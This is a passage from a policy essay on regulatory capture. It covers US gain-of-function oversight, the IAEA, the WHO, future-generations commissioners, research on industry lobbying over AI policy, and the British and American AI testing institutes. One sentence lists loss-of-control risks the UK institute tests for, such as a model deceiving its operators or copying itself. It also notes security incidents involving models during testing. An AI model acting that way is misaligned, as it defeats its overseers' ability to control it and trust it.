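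In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy that combined the rules on pandemic pathogens with older rules on research that others could misuse. Projects involving enhanced pandemic pathogens would need approval from the institution, the funding agency and the agency's parent department, if it had one. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

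### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

On 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 oversight policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and suspended projects that might qualify. It also required a replacement for the 2024 policy within 120 days, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that aims to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural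 life. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of microbes, but this one applies to any biological agent.

Work that *could* have one of these outcomes needs outside review. The scientist first declares in writing whether a proposal falls into either category, and the university certifies that declaration. The funding agency checks it and sends potentially dangerous proposals to a new independent body, which recommends whether to fund them. The agency then decides. After a false declaration, the scientist or university can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

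The new body may also audit up to 25% of scientists' declarations that their projects are safe. Suppose four of 1,000 declarations are mistaken. Auditing a random quarter would catch one of the four on average, with a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of missing them all. In Gujarat, re-checking 20% of pollution readings was enough to change auditors' behaviour. But those auditors submitted many readings and their pay came to depend on accuracy, whereas a virologist may propose only one dangerous experiment in a career and may sincerely believe it is safe.

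NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the suspended projects would remain paused until NIH had set its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to publish guidance, but a week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still described the work as paused and told institutions to keep watching for guidance.

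### Conflicts of interest and lost research

Critics argue that an agency shouldn't judge the danger of research it wants to fund. A programme manager who has spent years building up a field may take a finding of unacceptable risk as criticism of his own judgement. He knows the scientists, relies on them to review other proposals and probably trained in the same discipline. These ties could sway him without any financial incentive, and grants cost NIH money rather than bringing it in. The closest parallel is the Atomic Energy Commission, which also had to judge the safety of work it was meant to encourage, but cultural capture may matter more at NIH than commercial pressure.

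The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* calls for moving final decisions from NIH to a commission "free of any government agency biases or private financial interests". A Senate committee sent a bill with a similar aim, U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), to the full Senate in September 2025. The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board within the executive branch and bar agencies from funding high-risk projects that the board rejected.

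The 2026 policy only partly answers this objection. The review body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and the agencies may reject its advice. NIH is also still writing general safety rules for the scientists it funds. *Request for Comment* (2026), which NIH published in August, proposed replacing NIH's guidelines with a policy that covers all biological hazards and removes "red tape" for low-risk research.

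Scientists reply that regulators need expertise, and that most people who have it work in the field. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, so a board that excluded everyone with ties to it would lose many of the virologists best able to spot a dangerous step in a proposal. Including them might give the board the outlook it was meant to check. A board could let them give evidence but not vote, though its other members would then have to judge evidence they might not fully understand.

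The other objection is that useful research would be lost. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that broad bans would impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safe facilities and training instead. Supporters of the research say it shows which mutations to watch for in nature and which vaccines to stockpile.

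In *Headwinds and harm*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, the virologist Wain-Hobson challenges supporters of research that makes pathogens more dangerous to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from it. The challenge is reasonable, but it leaves out benefits to surveillance, which don't end in a product. The harder question for supporters is whether safer methods, such as computer models or experiments on weakened viruses, could have given the same warning.

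The suspensions suggest that the new rules can be too strict. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article also quotes Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky experiments, as saying that the policy might prove too lax or too strict because it is unclear how it will work in practice. At least one other supporter of regulation also worried about the policy's vague wording, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

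It is hard to say whether scientists captured the earlier system. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that officials had re-examined and revised the framework for more than 20 years, with help from outside reports and public comment. The 2014 pause also shows that the government could stop work its own agencies had chosen to fund. The conflict of interest is well documented, but the reviews were secret, so most of the evidence needed to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is not public.

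### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a dual mandate. Article II of its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve any military purpose. The agency helps countries plan nuclear power stations and use radiation in medicine and farming. It also sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, a system known as safeguards.

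Combining these duties was a deliberate bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to accept inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many might have refused inspections without that promise. An agency that only inspected might have avoided conflicts of interest but had fewer sites to inspect.

The two duties also conflict less than they did at the Atomic Energy Commission. Finding missing plutonium does not set back nuclear power in general, and the agency gains nothing from hiding the loss. Safeguards receive more than a third of its regular budget, the largest share of any programme. The conflict is sharper on reactor safety, because shutting an unsafe reactor would set back the industry the agency promotes. The agency publishes safety standards and offers reviews, but it cannot force a country to follow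 its advice.

After the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed that its experts check one in ten of the world's reactors at random. Governments that wanted to keep control of their own plants resisted, and the action plan they adopted in September 2011 left reviews voluntary. The governments under the agency's oversight had used pressure to limit that oversight, whatever the agency's own view of nuclear power.

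Inspected states also influence safeguards. A government may reject particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. Iran, like the factories in Gujarat, had some control over who inspected it. Before 1991, inspectors mostly checked the material that governments declared. They regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site while Iraq secretly did some of its work on a bomb there. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement, but each country can choose whether to accept it.

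The agency's 35-member Board of Governors consists of states, which may treat their allies more leniently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. A year later it made that finding against Iran. Iran had concealed a far larger programme for 18 years, so the different treatment does not prove favouritism, but South Korea's allies on the board made a formal finding against it less likely.

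There is also good evidence against capture. The United States pays about a quarter of the IAEA's regular budget. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents supporting an American claim about Iraqi uranium purchases were not authentic. The United States later tried to deny him a third term, but other governments supported him and he kept the job. The agency's board has reported Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Security Council. So the largest donor doesn't control the inspectors' findings, though member states do control how much the agency can inspect and what happens after it reports.

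### The World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates the international response to epidemics. Governments must report certain outbreaks to it, but it can't enter a country to investigate without permission. Governments pay it dues set by a formula, and donors make voluntary contributions, most of which they earmark for particular purposes.

Member states' dues paid for most of WHO's work into the 1970s. By 2020 they paid for less than a fifth of it, and donors set conditions on the use of nearly nine-tenths of voluntary contributions. The three largest contributors in 2022–23 were the United States (about $1.28 billion), Germany ($856 million) and the Gates Foundation ($830 million), a private foundation with no vote at WHO.

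When donors earmark their contributions, they can change an organisation's aims without anyone overruling its experts. WHO's donors have given generously to the campaign against polio, where they can count cases, but less readily to general preparedness. WHO cut its budget for outbreaks and crises by about half for 2014–15. Ebola then spread through West Africa, and the organisation had too few people to respond quickly. This is better evidence of goal drift than of capture, since preparedness could end up underfunded even if every donor was funding a good cause and none opposed it.

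Member governments have tried to fix this. In 2022 they agreed to raise dues to half of the core budget by about 2030. They approved 20% increases in 2023 and May 2025. Dues for 2026–27 nominally come to about a third of the $4.2 billion core budget.

The American withdrawal undid part of the gain. President Trump gave notice in January 2025, citing WHO's handling of COVID-19 and undue political influence by member states, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States had owed 22% of all dues, and without its share, dues cover about a quarter of the 2026–27 budget. WHO had already cut its planned budget from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and in late 2025 it expected to lose nearly a quarter of its staff by mid-2026.

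WHO's record in past epidemics doesn't fit well with capture by donors, which would make its officials most deferential to the countries that pay most. In 2014 WHO waited until August to declare the Ebola outbreak an international emergency. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that officials had worried in June about angering the affected countries, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and harming their economies. These countries were among WHO's poorest members and had no money to withhold.

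In January 2020 WHO leaders publicly praised China for its openness about the new coronavirus. Recordings obtained by a news agency showed officials complaining in private that China was withholding data. WHO's leaders apparently hoped that praise would bring more information. They depended on China for access to patients, samples and laboratories, which American funding could not secure. The United States accused WHO of being under Chinese control, although China gave WHO far less money than the United States did.

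WHO has also defied governments. During the SARS outbreak in 2003, its director general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, publicly criticised China for withholding information. WHO also advised travellers to avoid Toronto, which angered Canada, a substantial donor. It lifted the advice a week later after Canada protested, though it also cited a fall in new cases. WHO had less legal power over member states in 2003 than in 2020, so its willingness to confront them may depend largely on who leads it.

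Affected states therefore come closest to capturing WHO, because it depends on them for information and access. Donors have more influence over which programmes it can afford. More money from dues would help reduce donors' influence, but WHO's officials would still need permission to enter a country whose government has something to hide.

### Offices for future generations

Some countries have appointed an official to represent people not yet born. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* argues that giving future generations political power would give policy-makers a reason to consider their interests. It lists the creation of future-focused bodies in Finland, Singapore and the United Kingdom among recent successes. Offices in Israel, Hungary and Wales have long enough records to show what can happen after such an office opens.

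Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created its Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and appointed a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies and give opinions on bills in fields such as health, education, science and the environment, but not on defence. He had no veto, but he was entitled to reasonable time to prepare an opinion, so he could delay a bill. That gave him bargaining power, particularly when the government was in a hurry, and he used it to get long-term effects discussed in committee.

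Some Knesset members came to resent the commission's cost and its interference in their work. When Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not appoint a successor, and in 2010 it abolished the commission. The Knesset had created the commission by ordinary law, so an ordinary majority was enough to abolish it.

Hungary's parliament created a stronger office in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to fill it the following year. He investigated complaints from citizens and commented on bills. He could also take part in court cases and ask for the suspension of official decisions that threatened serious environmental damage. His office had a staff of about 35 and handled hundreds of complaints a year. After one investigation, it criticised the permits for a straw-burning power station near the Tokaj wine region, a World Heritage site.

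Viktor Orbán's government, elected in 2010 with a two-thirds majority, wrote a new constitution. From January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate ombudsmen, and Fülöp became one of two deputies. He resigned later that year. The deputy for future generations can still publish opinions and propose investigations or court cases, but the commissioner decides whether to pursue them. In 2018 the Constitutional Court struck down a bill that would have let people drill wells up to 80 metres deep without a permit. The deputy had criticised the plan, but the country's president took it to court.

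A 2015 law requires public bodies in Wales to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises these bodies, reviews their work and makes recommendations, but has never had the power to delay anything. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet the same aim. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016 to 2023, and Derek Walker then began a seven-year term.

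Howe's best-known intervention concerned a motorway planned near Newport. She argued at the public inquiry that the Welsh government had misread its own law when using it to justify the road. First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled the road in 2019, although the inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited the cost and the environmental damage, so it is unclear how much Howe's argument mattered. The law is also hard to enforce. The same year, a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge a school closure, because its duties were too general to give individuals a claim.

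### Power and survival

These histories suggest that governments remove offices that can delay decisions and tolerate those that can only advise, because advisory offices have little effect. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to protect future people, because the power an office needs to make ministers listen would also give them a reason to abolish it.

Three cases prove very little, however. If powers made no difference to survival and two of the three offices lost their independence for unrelated reasons, the adviser in Wales would still be the survivor one time in three. With six offices, three strong and three weak, the probability that three closures would hit exactly the strong ones by chance is 1 in 20, so that result would at least be suggestive. Researchers would also have to choose the offices and classify their powers before looking at which ones survived, since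 people tend to discuss these three because they fit the pattern.

Hungary fits the pattern less well than it first appears, because Orbán's government was weakening independent offices in general, a clear case of coalitional drift. The same constitution reduced the ombudsman for ethnic minorities to a deputy, even though that office had no special power to suspend decisions. It also ended the data protection commissioner's term early, which the EU's Court of Justice later ruled unlawful. The government might have downgraded Fülöp's office even if he had only written reports.

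The Welsh office survived in a friendlier political setting. Labour passed the 2015 law and led every Welsh government for the next ten years, so the office's early survival does not show that it could withstand a hostile majority. The Newport road case makes it hard to claim that the office had no effect, and advice that persuades an official early may leave no record.

Israel is the strongest evidence for the pattern, because legislators objected to the interference itself. But cost was another complaint, and the Knesset let the post lapse instead of abolishing it in the middle of a dispute. All three commissioners dealt mostly with pollution, planning, education and public services, where people alive today also stood to gain, and spent little time on extreme risks. An official who delayed a popular project to reduce a tiny chance of catastrophe would have fewer allies, even with the legal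 power to delay it.

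## Interviews and coded records of industry influence on AI policy

Most rules for advanced AI are too new to have produced enforcement records like those researchers study in banking or aviation. Researchers have therefore interviewed people close to policymaking about how companies try to influence it, and coded news articles and letters to regulators for signs of influence.

### What policy experts reported

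Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a table of possible channels of influence, picked the ones they considered most important in AI policy, and could add others.

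Most of these experts feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions for particular firms, and rules that bind the businesses using a model but not the developer that built it. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, the outcome Stigler's theory emphasises, and two of them doubted that it applied. One said AI developers had not yet made a commercial success of their products, though this reason has weakened since 2024. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, presumably because the cost alone keeps most newcomers out. Most interviewees did not believe that American AI policy was already captured.

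| Channel | Interviews | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would cost the United States an "arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university research that depends on companies' computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding the contents of training data |
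| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Claiming that only the engineers who build AI understand its risks |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund candidates who oppose "misguided" regulation |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending many comments on a federal guide to AI risks |

Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. One expert complained that companies keep attention on text and image generators, so that police and military uses of AI go unexamined. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they know far more about them than any official does.

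The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how well it works. Agenda-setting may rank first partly because the term covers almost any attempt to persuade. The sample also includes no current insider who could say what a developer had asked its lobbyists to achieve. This matters because many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, according to press reports cited by Wei and colleagues.

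### Coding the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is based on published reports. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news about AI regulation. The team used their notes and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate.

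The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection of articles about capture that the experts had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters articles from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. A Google News search for those months returned 24,629 results. The team narrowed these to 683 Reuters articles with words such as "antitrust" or "policy" in the title, and judged 181 of those suitable from their titles. It sampled 75 of the 181 and replaced any that turned out not to concern AI regulation.

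The coders found 249 instances of the mechanisms. All 25 of the experts' articles and 64 of the 75 from Reuters contained at least one. Companies' argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, and their complaints about red tape in 15.

These numbers depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' selection but only 3% of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door appeared in 24% compared with 5%. The low Reuters figure for lobbying is not good evidence that lobbying was rare during the summits, because Reuters reporters were probably writing about other things.

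The labels are also uncertain. Two people coded each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For 35 articles, they had no mechanism in common. They settled differences by discussion and dropped labels they could not agree on, which removes simple errors but leaves the result dependent on one team's shared outlook. The definitions are also very broad. A company that ignores privacy law counts as an instance even if the article is about a regulator punishing it, which suggests that the regulator is not captured.

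Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, but they also write that their findings show its "breadth and depth", and they want policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The disclaimer describes what their data support more accurately. Their list can still help investigators decide where to look.

### Letters to federal agencies

Companies state their views in their own words in the comments that American agencies invite on proposed rules and other questions. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. They removed very short comments and mass campaigns, then used a language model to extract the sources cited in each of the remaining 2,664.

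In comments submitted to regulators, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did, after adjusting for comment length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited laws and other legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, which suggests that firms leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

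Commenters of every kind cited their own work. More than half did so at least once, but 38 organisations accounted for 55% of all such citations. Thirteen of those organisations were civil society groups and ten were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone produce information capture. But their method is a poor test of Wagner's theory, because she was worried about the volume of material, and a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. The researchers also discarded supplementary reports attached to comments, where a firm might well put material meant to exhaust its readers. A count of sources also doesn't show who controls the facts. A developer that describes its own unpublished safety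 tests cites nobody, and the agency may have no other way to get that information. The interviews also point to control over information as a concern, since nine experts mentioned companies managing or withholding it and only one mentioned overload.

The "honest brokers" in the title are commenters who present officials with a wider range of options. Tran and colleagues apply the label to civil society groups because these groups cite many kinds of sources. But a campaigner can cite laws, journals and newspapers in favour of a single policy, and they did not record which policies the comments supported.

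Agencies may also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court.

### Opposite charges

People who agree that industry has too much influence over AI policy disagree about its aims. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf warns that powerful organisations could use safety regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the paper argues that such rules could entrench the leading companies and shut out smaller developers, and that existing proposals to prevent this are inadequate. Citing Metcalf, Dickinson says AI is highly exposed to capture because the technology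 changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make nearly the opposite accusation, arguing that companies use technologies presented as protecting privacy, fairness and safety to influence the law and escape existing rules. One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices. A company could argue that rules on data collection do not apply to it because it never collects the data, although it still profits from what the model learns. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, had earlier worried that talk of safety would give exploitative AI a "veneer of safety".

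Both charges could be true of the same company at different times. It might offer voluntary safety measures while it still hopes to avoid a law, then ask for a law modelled on those measures once it expects one to pass. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into regulation so that they spend little more while competitors have to catch up.

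R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares AI safety advocates to the "Baptists" in Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, whose sincere campaign helps somebody else profit. Some critics go further and accuse the advocates and the foundations that support them of capturing policymaking. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. That could lead to cultural capture by campaigners instead of companies.

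The advocates can reply that strict rules would not win them a market, and that their funding is a weak argument against them when everyone in the debate has funders. Companies also pay for government posts, according to one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, and several foundations support the laboratory behind Birhane's study. A better reply is that capture is an outcome, so lobbying alone does not show it. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, an online review of companies' positions, judged that strong regulation was "not on the table" in the United States, which suggests that the advocates' lobbying had mostly failed.

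Their lack of a profit motive does not fully answer the accusation of capture, since Carpenter and Moss's test covers activists as well as firms. But their accusers may also have interests at stake. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that complain of capture. They cite Adler's research on Boston, where claims that the taxi regulator was captured helped justify deregulating the ride-for-hire business.

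### Who supports a rule once it has a price

Public support for "regulation" is cheap until somebody writes the rule. Suppose a proposed safety test would cost every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for a rival that earns $100 million. A large company that wants protection should support the rule and object to any exemption for small firms, because the exemption would let the rival escape the cost. The other accounts predict different behaviour:

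| Account | Large developers' response to a substantial, known cost | Their response to an exemption for small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules protect established firms | Support, if rivals would suffer more | Oppose it |
| Safety talk is a way to avoid binding rules | Oppose the rule or offer a voluntary code | Still oppose the rule |
| Safety advocates have captured officials | Oppose the rule, but officials adopt it anyway | Still oppose the rule |
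| The company sincerely wants the rule | Support | Accept it if small firms pose little danger |

The evidence so far supports the second row more than the first. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing-power threshold for stricter duties. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites OpenAI's lobbying to keep its GPT models out of the Act's "high risk" class. In the United States, the September 2025 review found that every leading developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. All except Anthropic also wanted federal law to override state rules, even without an adequate federal replacement.

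Anthropic's support for SB 53, a 2025 California law, is harder to classify. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million, so it does little to keep small competitors out. But it mainly requires companies to publish safety practices and report incidents, and Anthropic already published its own practices. Its support for a law that required so little change is consistent with both sincere concern and the staffer's suspicion that companies like to codify what they already do. Its position on a rule that required expensive changes would be better evidence of its motives.

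Large developers may have an interest in barriers to entry even when they oppose regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology firms have often used existing rules to their advantage. The same paper lists doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies among the groups whose livelihoods AI may threaten. If a rule required a doctor to approve every diagnosis made by AI, patients might be safer, and doctors would keep their work regardless of what developers wanted.

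The third row is the hardest to test because a healthy regulator also adopts rules that companies dislike. The difference would show when new evidence made the danger look smaller, because captured officials would keep the rule and find another reason for it.

### Would the decision have been different?

Suppose a company asks an official to drop an audit requirement, and the official drops it. An interviewee remembers the meeting and a journalist reports it, so a coder records an instance of lobbying. None of them knows whether the official had already decided to drop the requirement because the agency could not find enough auditors. A draft from before the meeting would help answer this, as would a comparison with similar requirements that no company opposed.

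Researchers outside AI have compared what commenters requested with what agencies adopted, with mixed results. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite computational studies of large numbers of comments, which found at best weak links between requests and outcomes. They could not run a similar test because many of the 40 consultations they studied had not led to a regulation.

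Studies of comments and news articles can also miss the most important influence. If a company persuades officials not to propose a rule, there may be no consultation to comment on and no event for Reuters to cover.

Most of the material also concerns disputes over copyright, privacy, competition and discrimination, where injured people and their lawyers can contest what companies claim. Deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon involves fewer people and more secrecy, so a company's account of the danger may go unchallenged. Researchers can still record what companies ask for without waiting for a catastrophe, if someone keeps the drafts and minutes.

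## Oversight bodies for advanced AI since 2023

Governments began setting up bodies to test advanced AI in 2023, so there is already a short public record of their original goals and their work. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one that November. Both bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names, and neither can stop a company from releasing a model.

### The British institute

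Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do its own research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The tests would cover the help a model could give to criminals and weapon-makers, harms to society such as bias, weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

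The paper said the institute would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a release. The government also partly separated safety from promotion. The Taskforce had looked for new uses of AI in public services and ways to strengthen Britain's AI industry, and those jobs stayed with civil servants in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The separation was only partial because the institute is also part of DSIT. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was similarly part of a ministry that also promoted the industry.

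On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would gain a criminal misuse team, run with the Home Office, and work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory, but would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government also hoped the change would raise public confidence in AI and speed up its adoption.

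Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of its early tests. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described a turn towards the use of AI in defence and warned that such use carries its own security risks.

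Dropping bias could have left more time for extreme risks such as weapons and loss of control, but the announcement didn't mention loss of control. Like bias, fraud and abuse images are not extreme risks. They happen every day and police can count them, so work on them tends to crowd out work on rarer dangers.

The institute kept working on it anyway. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also wrote that it had found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter is good evidence that the institute kept its original purpose when it changed its name.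 It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because Burnham asked the institute to publish it and wanted AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency.

DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" while the models it tests kept improving. In October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the government spread this evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's budget would rise to £100 million a year.

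### The American centre

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Its 2024 strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. It and the British institute jointly published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

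The Trump administration left the AI Safety Institute out of an AI summit in Paris in early 2025, and the institute narrowly escaped deep cuts. On 29 May, Axios expected the new name to keep the word "safety" (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation, pro-science".

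Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CDO Magazine reported, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators, although the institute had no power to regulate or censor anyone. He wanted the new centre to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. Asking the centre to enhance the products it evaluates gives it a dual mandate, even though no statute created one.

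In MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an advocacy group for AI safeguards described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's early work supports this. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the centre had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

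The centre's public evaluations did change, and now concentrated on Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST says it evaluated in April 2026. One innocent explanation is that anyone can download these models, so the centre needs nobody's permission to test them. But an unfavourable report on a Chinese model also harms no American company.

In the autumn of 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a term he thought better captured the technology's promise, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI was renamed a second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Only the name changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's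 role in the same words as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The more serious changes were not announced. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's own director would fill in. Other staff left too. By August, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. NIST does list a guide to handling incidents during training and testing under the centre's newest name, which can help companies but doesn't tell the public what any particular model can do.

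Two former officials then claimed that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. The officials spoke anonymously, and nobody has shown that the White House altered any of the centre's findings. Still, the centre would be easier to redirect than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has a founding statute and commissioners with fixed terms. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

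| | UK, 2023–24 | UK, late 2026 | US, 2023–24 | US, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated scope | Misuse, harm to society, safeguards, loss of control | Security and crime; no focus on bias | National security, public safety, individual rights | Industry's contact for testing and research |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None | None |
| Budget | £100 million for the Taskforce at the start | £60 million a year, plus £120 million promised | About $10 million a year | About $10 million a year |
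| Access to companies' models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Published evaluations | Began in 2024 | Continuing | Began in 2024, on American models | Stopped by August, after a run on Chinese models |

The American centre therefore changed more than the British one, and its most important changes happened between renamings.

### Testing by invitation

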